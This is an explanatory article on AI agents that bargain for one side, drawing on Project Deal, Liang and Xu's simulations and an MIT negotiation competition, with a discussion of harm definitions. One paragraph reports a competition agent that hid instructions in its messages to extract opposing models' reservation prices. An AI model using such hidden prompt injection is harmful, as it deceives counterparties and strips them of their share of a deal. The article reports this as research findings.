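# AI agents that negotiate, bid and litigate for one side

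## What does it mean for an AI agent to represent one side of a contest?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for people as well as answering their questions. It can browse websites, send messages, fill in forms and spend money. When an agent haggles over a used car, bids for a painting or contests a parking fine, it works for one side, and a good result for that side often means a worse one for somebody else. Developers train AI systems to be both helpful and harmless, and it is not obvious what being harmless means for an agent that works for one side.

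In law and economics, the *principal* is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts, and the *counterparty* is whoever is on the other side of the negotiation, auction or dispute, with or without an agent. Estate agents, lawyers and brokers acted for principals long before software did, and researchers use the same word when the agent is an AI. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents that negotiate "on behalf of their principals".

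A US appeals court treated a shopping agent in much the same way. Amazon had sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can place orders for its users, for entering the Amazon store without authorisation. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out an order that had blocked Comet. The court reasoned that the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers, because the agent acts only when its user tells it to. The case continues, and the ruling is about access to a website, not bargaining, but the court attributed the agent's act to the principal, which is the ordinary idea of representation.

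### What agents now do for their principals

OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, in September 2026, and on 2 December it opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes a feature of ChatGPT that browses the web, sends emails and makes purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. In the United States, the user can approve those purchases through a ChatGPT Wallet, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). Much of this is clerical work with no opponent, but OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2026) also advertises a dot that detects an increase in the user's internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another of its examples, a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match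 policy and, once the user approves, starts a request for the store to refund the $300.

Muse, the rival agent from Meta, bargains openly. When Muse launched in September 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it reads the user's email, books travel, negotiates and pays with the user's card. A separate system lets low-risk tasks through and asks the user before anything consequential. One user said on social media that Muse had negotiated a lower internet bill, and ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that people also use it for product returns and unpaid parking tickets. These accounts are anecdotal, and the software may not have done all the work. Human contractors placed some of the calls that users made through Muse, according to internal posts that Reuters saw (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta is testing human callers behind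 its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*).

Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that Muse had passed 10 million users by late October and that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. The fee would give Meta an interest in completing the sale that the buyer, who is the principal, does not share. Full representation means working for one side only, so a commercial agent may not provide it.

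Companies started using AI negotiating agents before consumers did. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about a fifth of them had signed standard terms that often nobody negotiated, because the human buyers needed to negotiate them would have cost more than they brought in. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* describes the chatbot Walmart adopted to negotiate by text with these suppliers' human representatives. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, distinguish three kinds of system: those that only assist a human negotiator, those that adjust prices within set limits, and those that handle a negotiation end to end. They put Walmart's agent for frequently purchased, low-margin goods in the last group, since it settles replenishment terms without human approval.

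Walmart now also deals with agents that act for its customers. In October 2026, it introduced a gateway and a set of terms for customers who shop through AI assistants (*Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers*, 2026), so a purchase can have software on both sides. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already tested this in *Project Deal* (2026), where Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of its employees in an office marketplace. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and no human stepped in once trading had begun.

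### One car, three prices

Suppose a seller would accept no less than $6,000 for a car, and a buyer would pay no more than $8,000. Each figure is a *reservation price*, the worst price that party would accept. The gap between the two prices is the *surplus*, in this case $2,000, which a deal divides between the buyer and the seller.

If the car sells for a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − $6,000 and the buyer gains $8,000 − *p*. The total gain is $2,000 whatever the price. How the buyer and seller split this surplus depends on how good the seller's agent is.

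| Outcome | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | none | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Weak agent for the seller | $6,800 | $800 | $1,200 | $2,000 |
| Equal split | $7,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Strong agent for the seller | $7,600 | $1,600 | $400 | $2,000 |

Both parties gain from a sale at any of these prices. Even the buyer who faces the strong agent ends up $400 better off than with no car. But the choice among the prices is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. If the seller swaps the weak agent for the strong one, the price rises from $6,800 to $7,600, which moves $800 from the buyer to the seller and creates no new value. Whether the contest is zero-sum therefore depends on which outcomes one compares.

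The table shows both reservation prices, but in a real sale each party usually knows only its own. Much of an agent's skill lies in working out how high the buyer would go without revealing how low the seller would. The table also measures dollars rather than welfare. Because $800 can matter a great deal to a buyer on low wages and very little to a dealer with a full lot, a price can be zero-sum in money and still hurt one side more than it helps the other. The equal split is the midpoint and a useful reference, but calling it the fair price would need a separate argument.

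### When a better agent costs the counterparty, and when it does not

In the car sale, a better agent for one side necessarily leaves the other side with less, provided that the sale would go through with either agent and only the price can vary. The buyer's gain is then $2,000 minus the seller's, so an agent that gets more for the seller leaves less for the buyer. Many real tasks come close to this. In the television refund request, the purchase has already happened and only the money is undecided. A parking fine is similar, at least in terms of money, because the driver keeps whatever the city doesn't collect.

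The claim can fail if the sale might not happen with a weaker agent. A weak agent might miss the buyer's message, or open at $9,000 and refuse to lower the price until the buyer gives up. Both parties then gain nothing. A strong agent that closes at $7,600 leaves the buyer $400 better off than no sale would.

Walmart used a chatbot to seek agreements that its human buyers had mostly not found worth pursuing. *AI powers procurement at Walmart*, published by ASCM, a professional association for supply-chain managers, reports that the company's pilot reached agreement with 64% of the participating suppliers, against a goal of 20%, in 11 days on average. These results do not show that the suppliers came out ahead. Walmart saved 1.5% and got longer payment terms, and a supplier who waits longer for its money is in effect lending to its customer. More than 80% of suppliers called the system straightforward,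 but that describes how easy it was to use. Suppliers may have gained something valuable in exchange, such as more business or more certainty, but these figures do not measure it.

A second hint comes from Project Deal, where participants with the stronger of two Claude models got better prices and completed about two more deals each. In each deal, the counterparty also wanted the trade, if their agent judged well. But some of the extra deals may have been taken from other participants, since the stronger and weaker agents were in the same market and several people could want the same bicycle.

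The claim can also fail when the two sides can negotiate more than the price. Suppose the seller also owns winter tyres that fit only this car and are worth $100 to the seller and $500 to the buyer. The weak agent never mentions them and sells the car alone for $6,800. A better agent asks the buyer about winter driving and sells the car and tyres together for $7,200. The seller, who values the two together at $6,100, gains $1,100 instead of $800. The buyer, who values them at $8,500, gains $1,300 instead of $1,200. The total surplus rises from $2,000 to $2,400.

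Negotiation researchers call this *creating* value, as opposed to *claiming* it. The usual method is logrolling, in which each side gives way on the issue it cares about less, as when the seller gives way on the tyres and the buyer on the price. Vaccaro and colleagues built the distinction into a competition among AI agents. The agents negotiated only the price of a chair, but they could trade off several issues in both a tenancy and a job offer.

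Creating value does not ensure that the counterparty gets any of it, because dividing the larger surplus is still zero-sum. For the car and tyres together, any price between $6,900 and $7,300 leaves both sides better off than the weak agent's sale did. But if an agent finds the tyres and then holds out for $8,000, the buyer gains only $500, compared with $1,200 under the weak agent's sale.

A tougher agent is also not necessarily a better one. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, agents with more forceful instructions claimed more when they reached a deal, but they reached deals less often. When a deal fails, each side loses its whole share of the surplus. For the car, the two sides together would lose $2,000, which is more than the buyer alone could lose from any change in price, measured against the weak agent's benchmark of $1,200.

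### The helpful, honest and harmless target

The standard that makes all this awkward for AI developers dates from December 2021, when AI assistants mostly wrote text in reply to a single user. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed calling an AI system "aligned" if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They meant this target, which became known as HHH, to be simple and memorable. Their follow-up, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), described the 2021 work as "step zero" and reported training models towards the target using people's judgements of the models' answers.

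The 2021 account defines helpfulness as a clear attempt to do the task the user sets, as long as it is not harmful. Honesty means giving accurate information and fairly stating how sure the system is. Harmlessness means that the system should not be offensive or discriminatory, should refuse to aid dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and should take care when its advice could have serious consequences. The account adds that what counts as harmful will vary with people, cultures and context, but it gives no guidance on haggling.

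Askell and colleagues expected helpfulness to the user to conflict with harmlessness to others when someone asks for help with a harmful activity. In an appendix, they describe alignment as the degree to which two agents rank outcomes in the same order. They conclude that one AI very likely cannot be maximally aligned with any two different humans, because the humans' desires will conflict somewhere. Developers therefore need to know whom they are asking the system to be helpful, honest and harmless towards.

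In the car sale, the seller ranks $7,600 first, then $7,000, then $6,800, then no sale. The buyer ranks $6,800 first, then $7,000, then $7,600, then no sale. Both rank no sale last, but they rank the three prices in opposite order. An agent that seeks a higher price for the seller therefore works against the buyer's preferences.

The assistant can refuse to help with the bomb, but refusing doesn't solve the problem with the car, because the buyer then loses the car as well. If the agent agrees to sell but bargains weakly, it betrays the seller's trust. Selling the car also isn't harmful in the way that helping with the bomb is. Both parties want the sale, and helping one of them on the price means the other does worse.

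Philosophical theories differ on whether that loss is a *harm*. Askell and colleagues addressed a related question when they observed that if failing to give someone a benefit always counts as harming them, then helpfulness and harmlessness become one criterion. They kept the two apart because active harm is easier to distinguish from a withheld benefit in practice. The distinction is harder to draw in bargaining, where one can describe the strong agent as taking $800 from the buyer or as declining to give it to the buyer. The same ambiguity arises for the seller if the seller's agent settles for $6,800 to spare the buyer, leaving the seller $800 short.

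## How much does the other side lose to a stronger or harsher agent?

The $800 that the strong agent moved from the car's buyer to its seller was invented. Researchers have measured real losses by having AI agents bargain many times while varying an agent's model or instructions. Relative to what was at stake, most of the losses they found are smaller than the one in the car sale. Some of the tactics that caused a counterparty the largest losses gained the principal little or nothing.

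An agent can affect whether the two sides reach a deal, how much value the deal creates, and who gets that value. These effects are easy to confuse. An agent may report excellent prices because it bargains well, or because it abandons every sale that would have brought a poor price. In the second case, its counterparties lose far more than its prices suggest.

### What a better model is worth in an office market

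Project Deal, the market in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings, gives the clearest figures for ordinary haggling. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of the 69 participants for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each participant had $100 to spend. Anthropic then ran the same market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, Anthropic randomly assigned each participant either Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one run, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, and participants did not learn which one until they had answered a survey about all four.

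The same goods were on offer in every run, so Anthropic could compare the prices that different models got for them. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Across all 782 sales, after adjusting for differences between items and runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so the extra $2.68 a buyer paid when facing Opus instead of Haiku was roughly a fifth of the price of a typical item.

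The two effects nearly cancel if both sides move from Haiku to Opus. The estimates imply that the price then rises by only 23 cents ($2.68 minus $2.45). The counterparty loses because its agent is weaker, and it would recover most of that loss by using the better model too.

It is harder to tell how much of the counterparty's gain the $2.68 took away, because that depends on the buyer's reservation price. A buyer who would have paid $40 for a $12 item barely notices the increase, while one who would have paid $15 loses almost all the benefit of the purchase. Anthropic also points out that completed sales are not a random sample. If Opus agents were better at finding eager buyers, part of their advantage came from choosing customers rather than getting higher prices from the same ones. The gap may also have been smaller than it would be elsewhere, since the participants were volunteers trading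 with colleagues and Anthropic did not try to make the market competitive.

The evidence is mixed on whether Opus agents made deals more likely. Opus users completed 2.07 more deals each on average, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But an item listed by an Opus agent was only about seven percentage points more likely to sell, and that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The price effect is a transfer from one participant to another, and the experiment doesn't establish how much new value came with it.

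### When strength adds value and when it only moves it

Total value is easier to measure in a simulation, where the researcher knows what every outcome is worth to each side. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In their game, a manufacturer that makes a product for $30 a unit bargains with a shop that resells it for $60. Only the shop knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two agents have up to ten rounds to agree on how many units the shop will buy and the total price.

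In the game, the order quantity determines the size of the surplus, and the payment divides it. The shop misses sales if it orders too few units and wastes stock if it orders too many.

The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time, so capability made more difference to the size of the surplus. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the three companies' flagship models realised 98.9% of the greatest possible surplus, their mid-tier models 96.4%, and the older baseline models 91.0%. The flagships also took longer, averaging 3.25 rounds against 2.75 for the baselines. Liang and Xu told the agents that value shrank with each round of delay, and once they subtracted that loss, the flagships' advantage over the baselines disappeared. The figures before that subtraction are probably the better guide for agents that exchange offers in seconds, but not for negotiations that wait for human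 approval at every round.

The most serious losses came from weak agents making mistakes. Liang and Xu instructed every agent to refuse a contract that would lose money. Baseline models still agreed to contracts that lost one party money in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for flagships. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did so in 36.2%. Usually the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. It would have been better off with no deal, unlike the buyers in the car example. The seller was a copy of the same model, so the loss came from the buyer's own miscalculation rather than the seller's greater skill.

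Consumer markets carry the same risk. Liang and Xu cite Zhu, Sun, Nian and colleagues (2025) to warn that erratic agents can cost their users money there. Anthropic cites the same researchers for finding that a model's size affects how well it negotiates, which is close to Anthropic's own finding.

Liang and Xu paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini to test how a stronger agent affects a weaker one. Every mixed pair reached a deal, and the total surplus was statistically indistinguishable from that of pairs using the same model on both sides. Only the way the buyer and seller divided the surplus changed. The table gives the buyer's share in each pairing and how much a buyer lost by facing the stronger seller.

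| Buyer's agent | Share against GPT-5-mini | Share against GPT-5.2 | Loss to the stronger seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 35.2% | 6.7 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | 37.9% | 14.4 points |

Sellers also lost to stronger buyers. A GPT-5-mini seller kept 10.4 points less of the surplus when GPT-5.2 was buying, and a GPT-5.2 seller kept 2.7 points less. On the car sale's $2,000 surplus, this range of losses would be $54 to $288, well short of $800. GPT-5.2's advantage as a seller seems to have come from waiting, since it held out almost half a round longer than GPT-5-mini.

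GPT-5-mini could already find nearly all the value in this game, so a stronger opponent could add little. One pair of models can't establish a general rule, but the result suggests that more capable agents increase the surplus while basic errors are still common, and that once both sides are competent, further skill mostly helps an agent claim a larger share.

### Strong models with different habits

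Project Deal and the pairing of GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini each used models from a single company. When Liang and Xu compared models from different companies, general ability no longer predicted which model would do better.

When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. All the models were given the same kind of prompt, so each company's models appear to have different bargaining habits, although the experiment can't show what in their training produced them. When the companies' flagship models bargained with one another, Google's Gemini-3-Pro did best, keeping about 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller, and 21% when the buyer was Gemini-3-Pro, but it got 61% when buying from Gemini-3-Pro.

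A counterparty therefore can't predict its losses from how advanced the opposing model is. Someone buying from Qwen3-Max would have done far better than someone buying from the less capable GPT-5-mini. A company that used Qwen3-Max in both departments would have had a good agent for purchasing and a poor one for sales.

Patience had the largest influence on how the surplus was divided, ahead of the model's company and its capability. Liang and Xu set patience by telling both agents how fast each side's value shrank with delay. A $100 gain that comes one round later is worth $90 to an agent with a patience of 0.9 and $40 to an agent with a patience of 0.4. The impatient side loses more from another round, so it should accept a worse offer. In the negotiations that involved GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, buyers got about 67% of the surplus when they were the patient side and about 26% when the seller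 was.

Even so, the agents took less advantage of impatience than economic theory predicts. When the buyer was impatient and the seller patient, a fully rational seller would in theory leave the buyer about 13% of the surplus. When models played copies of themselves, the buyers kept 40%. When the buyer was the patient side, its predicted share was 91%, but it got 71%. All nine models reached splits closer to even than the theory predicts, though nobody had asked them to be generous. It is unclear whether this reflects something like a norm of fairness or just imperfect calculation. If the cause is poor calculation, better models could remove the pattern, and an impatient buyer would then lose up to 27 percentage points of the surplus, with no increase in total value.

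These comparisons have limits. Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the split to patience, but the four factors in that analysis (patience, model tier, demand and who made the first offer) together explained only about 15% of the total variation. The agents also knew exactly what each outcome was worth to their principals, which real agents seldom do.

### Do harsh tactics pay?

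A principal who wants more from a negotiation can also tell the same model to be tougher. In Project Deal, some participants asked for a friendly approach, and one said it was important to come across as "nice and not a haggler". Others wanted their agents to start with very low offers and bargain hard. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining.

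The aggressive sellers got about $6 more for their goods, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference fell to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Their goods were not significantly more or less likely to sell, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less. The experiment found no evidence that the aggression itself made the other side worse off. However, the participants chose their own instructions, and with only 69 of them the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

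Anthropic tested instructions more directly in a second market, *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for something better. The company later re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Colliander (2026) reports in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, that 201 employees took part. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to make sure that everybody, not only their own employee, got a book they liked.

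People with ruthless agents, which looked after only their own side, did better than people with cooperative agents by an average of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus produced a gain six times as large, about 0.12. People therefore lost little by having an agent that also looked after the other side. The 0.02 doesn't measure what the counterparties lost, though, because it compares two groups of principals in a shared market. Others may have gained the whole 0.02, or part of it may have gone to nobody.

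Books may also be an unusually easy case for cooperation. If one person prefers history and another prefers crime fiction, a swap can please both, and a ruthless agent gains little by blocking it. When two sides negotiate only over price, one side's gain is the other's loss. The agents in Project Swap also knew little about their principals. Participants had ranked ten books, and each agent's ranking agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about the people they represented, not because they traded badly. Participants had more to lose from their own agent misjudging their taste than from a ruthless agent on the other side.

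The largest test of tone is a competition that Vaccaro and colleagues organised. Entrants wrote the instructions for their agents, which all ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. In the final round, 197 agents each negotiated with every other agent over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer, taking both roles in each. Including an earlier round over a used table, there were 180,098 negotiations. The researchers scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for *warmth*, meaning friendliness and empathy for the other side's needs, and separately for *dominance*, meaning firm advocacy of one's own needs, so an agent could score high on both.

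Warm agents reached deals more often, and in the tenancy and the job offer they also created more total value and earned more for themselves. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned less than cold ones, and their effect on total value was no longer significant. Their overall advantage came from avoiding breakdowns, even though they took a smaller share of each agreement. Dominant agents again took a larger share of each deal but reached fewer deals.

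A counterparty facing a dominant agent is less likely to reach a deal and gets a smaller share if it does. The agent's principal also risks losing the deal but gets a larger share if there is one. Because these effects offset each other for the principal, a harsh agent can seriously harm the other side for almost no benefit.

The car sale can show the size of the mismatch, again with invented numbers. Suppose the seller's agent closes 80% of sales at $7,000 if it is gentle, and 60% at $7,300 if it is harsh. With the harsh agent, the seller's average gain falls from $800 to $780 and the buyer's falls from $800 to $420. The harsh agent therefore costs the seller $20 and the buyer $380 on average. The whole $400 is surplus lost on the additional sales that fail, since the higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller.

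In the competition, the average agent reached a deal over the chair in 68% of negotiations, with individual agents ranging from 40% to 86%. If harsher instructions lowered an average agent's rate to 58%, the agent would need to earn about 17% more from each deal to earn the same total.

Some entrants built ruthless agents. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release about the published version of the study, describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was instructed that only winning mattered. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" was instructed to build rapport and then use everything it learned to get as much as it could. It did well at reaching deals, creating value and claiming value, and its counterparts rated it favourably. A counterparty therefore learns little from a friendly tone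 alone, since an agent can be friendly whether or not it makes concessions.

Vaccaro and colleagues claim higher overall earnings for warm agents in the negotiations with several issues, where a breakdown wastes the most, but not in the negotiation over the price of the chair. The release's headline finding, that warm agents consistently outperform cold ones, is broader than that. The entrants also wrote their own instructions, so the warm agents may have differed from the others in ways that the scores don't capture. In a continuing relationship, a reputation for harshness could make breakdowns even more frequent, but the experiment did not test this because each pair met without any memory of earlier meetings.

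Deception worked better than plain harshness. One entrant's agent hid instructions in its messages that tricked opposing language models into revealing their reservation prices, the worst terms they would accept, and then used this information to press for more. It was among the best at claiming value but in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, which lowered its overall ranking. A buyer whose reservation price is exposed can lose nearly the whole surplus, however well its agent bargains otherwise. The winner of the competition, "NegoMate", used a more ordinary method, reasoning through its aims, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before each negotiation. MIT Sloan notes that it could repeat this preparation in almost 400 negotiations, which no human would have time to do.

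Many entrants had expected ruthless agents to win, according to an article from MIT Sloan. Those who took part in both rounds wrote less warm and more dominant instructions in the second. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure may have caused the shift, since entrants had just seen how they compared with others. If principals in real markets react the same way, agents could become harsher even where harshness doesn't improve results.

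### Why instructions mattered in one market and not in another

Anthropic found almost no effect from asking agents to be aggressive, while Vaccaro and colleagues found large differences between agents that varied only in their instructions. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how far the instructions replaced what the agents already knew about negotiation. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, a standard preface told each agent to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take all its behaviour from the entrant's text, which sometimes laid out a detailed strategy. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the agents received a few remarks about style on top of what Claude already knew about bargaining. The remarks changed how the agents wrote, sometimes dramatically (one negotiated throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy), but seem to have changed their offers much less.

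The kind of market also matters. The competition confined two agents to a single negotiation, where one side's stubbornness could only end in a concession or a breakdown. In an office market with more than 500 items, a buyer who dislikes one seller's attitude can often spend the money elsewhere, so toughness gives the seller less leverage. Anthropic does not regard the question as settled and cites Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that how people prompt their agents does affect the results.

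The effect of patience fits this explanation. Telling an agent that its principal can wait is also an instruction, and in Liang and Xu's game it moved the split by about 40 points, more than any change of model. They point out that a principal can set an agent's patience freely, regardless of how much delay would actually hurt the principal. This setting changes which offers the agent will accept, while a request to be aggressive may change only its tone. The comparison is limited because the game's agents knew each other's patience, and a real counterparty would have to guess it or believe what the agent claimed.

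The results on capability are easier to reconcile. In both Project Deal and the pairing within OpenAI's family, the more capable of two related models took more from the other. In tests that paired models from different companies, the more capable model didn't reliably take more when the two had different bargaining habits. A counterparty can therefore expect to lose something when an opponent upgrades to a better version of the same model, but can't predict much when the opponent switches to another company's model.

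All of this evidence is also older than the agents that people now use. Project Deal used models from late 2025, and newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as their companies' top models. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and agreed to ruinous contracts more often than any other model in Liang and Xu's game, so the competition's lessons about tone come from fairly weak negotiators. Stronger agents on both sides would make fewer mistakes. The price effects nearly cancelled out in Project Deal, which suggests that equally matched agents would leave prices about where they were. If the agents were unequal, the side with the weaker one would still lose money.

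### Losses that people did not notice

Participants in Project Deal who had the weaker agent, Haiku, got worse prices than those who had Opus, but they did not rate their deals as less fair. Anthropic asked participants to rate the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. An average near the midpoint of this scale could hide strong complaints in opposite directions, but satisfaction ratings were also similar. Opus users were slightly more satisfied with their deals, and the difference was not statistically significant.

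Participants also ranked the four runs by what they had bought and sold in each. Among the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run, a split that could easily be chance. These participants could compare their own results across runs, but someone who buys one used bicycle from one agent sees a single price and can't tell what a weaker agent would have charged.

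## Is being out-bargained a harm?

A buyer pays the higher price even if they never learn that a weaker agent would have charged less. Whether paying it harms them depends on what we compare it with. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes the *comparative account* as the most widely accepted definition of harm. On this account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. The alternative outcome is called the *baseline*, and there are at least three possible baselines for the buyer who pays $7,600 for the car.

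| Baseline | Buyer's gain at the baseline | Buyer's gain at $7,600 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | $0 | $400 | $400 better off |
| Equal split ($7,000) | $1,000 | $400 | $600 worse off |
| Weak agent for the seller ($6,800) | $1,200 | $400 | $800 worse off |

Two people can agree on every figure here and still disagree about whether the seller's agent harmed the buyer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes the same ambiguity when a trader charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is better off than with no sale but worse off than with a fair one. According to the entry, the choice of description is unimportant to the final moral verdict, because both identify the same shortfall. The choice matters more for an AI agent told to avoid harm, since the first baseline permits the $7,600 sale and the other two forbid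 it.

### Why a weaker agent makes a bad baseline

An agent could not use any bargaining skill if it had to leave nobody worse off than a weaker agent would have, a rule that the experiments with mismatched agents suggest. An agent that sells the car for $6,800 leaves the buyer worse off than one that would have sold it for $6,400, and that agent leaves the buyer worse off than one that would have taken $6,200. Only an agent that sells for $6,000, which gives the buyer the whole surplus, would satisfy the rule.

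Obeying the rule also costs the principal exactly what it saves the counterparty, so a seller whose agent holds back can make the same complaint as the buyer. If the rule protected both parties against every alternative agent, no price would satisfy it, because any price leaves one of them worse off than another price would have.

A developer could try to stop the regress by naming a single benchmark, such as a typical human seller. The rule then caps the agent's price, but a worse benchmark seller can raise the cap. If the benchmark seller would have got $6,800, the agent can't charge more than that. If the benchmark seller is so clumsy that the buyer would have walked away, the baseline is no deal, and the agent may charge anything up to $8,000. It is also unclear why the buyer should be entitled to benefit from mistakes that some other seller would have made.

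### Formal definitions of harm

Richens and colleagues wanted a definition of harm precise enough for a machine to calculate. They keep the comparative account but replace "without it" with a specific *default action*, which whoever applies the definition must choose. In simplified notation:

harm = expected value of max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(actual))

*U*(actual) is how well off the person is, and *U*(default) is how well off they would have been if the agent had taken the default action. The expected value allows for uncertainty about what would have happened. The maximum counts only the cases in which the default would have been better, so a benefit to one person can't cancel a harm to another.

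The paper's main example is medical. A disease kills half of the people who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while a second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but the definition distinguishes the two. Compared with no treatment, the first harms nobody, while the second does harm because half of the patients it kills, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered on their own.

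In the car sale, the outcomes are certain, so the formula subtracts one gain from another. If the default action is to keep the car, selling it for $7,600 does no harm. If the default is to propose an equal split, the harm is $600, and if it is to bargain as the weak agent would, the harm is $800. These results match the table of baselines, but the formula doesn't determine which default is the right one.

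Giving harm more weight doesn't remove the need to choose. Richens and colleagues propose that an agent subtract from its objective the harm it causes, multiplied by a number λ that measures its aversion to harm. They apply this to the welfare of the agent's own user, but a seller's agent could subtract the buyer's harm from the seller's gain. With the equal split as the default, and a price *p* of at least $7,000, the agent would maximise

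(*p* − 6,000) − λ(*p* − 7,000).

Each extra dollar on the price changes this total by 1 − λ. If the weight λ is below 1, the agent charges as much as the buyer will pay. If λ is above 1, it stops at $7,000, the price set by the baseline.

Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing a default, but one of their examples suggests that defaults often come from obligations. Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. If she owes him nothing, the natural default is that she keeps them, so she hasn't harmed him. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him. Her physical actions are the same in both cases, and only her obligation differs. Richens and colleagues deny that the default must always be the morally preferable action, since researchers can use a placebo as the default in a drug trial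 without recommending placebos. But in Alice's case, the definition can be used to identify a harm only after someone has decided what she owes.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a *default utility*, which is a level of welfare rather than an action. On their definition, an action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- The person's actual outcome is worse than the default utility.
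- The action, rather than some available alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

They add a third condition for *strict harm*: the alternative would not have left the person even worse off. A self-driving car that swerves into a fence to avoid a deadlier crash may therefore harm its passenger without strictly harming them.

The second condition alone would count skilled bargaining as harm, just as the weaker-agent rule does. At any price above $6,000, the seller's agent could have charged less, so its choice caused the buyer to do worse than they could have. Only the first condition prevents this result. With a default utility of zero, the buyer's $400 gain is above the threshold and the sale does no harm, but with a default of $1,000 the sale is a harm. Beckers and colleagues illustrate the choice of default with a customer who leaves no tip. They would say the customer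 harmed the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. They accept that reasonable people can disagree about the default, and they regard this flexibility as an advantage.

The two definitions can disagree about the same sale. Suppose a buyer haggles so badly that any ordinary seller would have got $7,600. The definition by Richens and colleagues compares the agent's behavior with a default action. If that action is ordinary bargaining, the strong agent does no harm, because the buyer would have paid as much anyway. Beckers and colleagues' definition uses a default utility, which sets a minimum result for the buyer. If the default utility is $1,000, the agent does harm, because the buyer ended up below that minimum and the agent could have asked for less.

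Measuring harm against a minimum result can implicate people who had little to do with the sale. Richens and colleagues object that if Bob could have scared off a robber with a golf club, Beckers and colleagues must say that Alice harmed Bob by keeping her clubs. In the same way, a neighbour who owned a price guide and didn't lend it would have harmed the car's buyer. For a negotiating agent, a default action seems the better baseline because it focuses on what the agent did, though someone still has to say which way of bargaining is the default.

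### Losses that wrong nobody

If the default depends on what people owe each other, the definition of harm can include that obligation. A *setback* leaves someone worse off than a baseline, while a *wrong* violates something that another person owed them. Either can occur without the other. A shop that loses customers to a better shop suffers a setback but is not wronged. A seller's agent might wrong a buyer by lying about the car's accident record, but the buyer suffers no setback if they ignore the lie and pay $6,800, the price they would have paid anyway.

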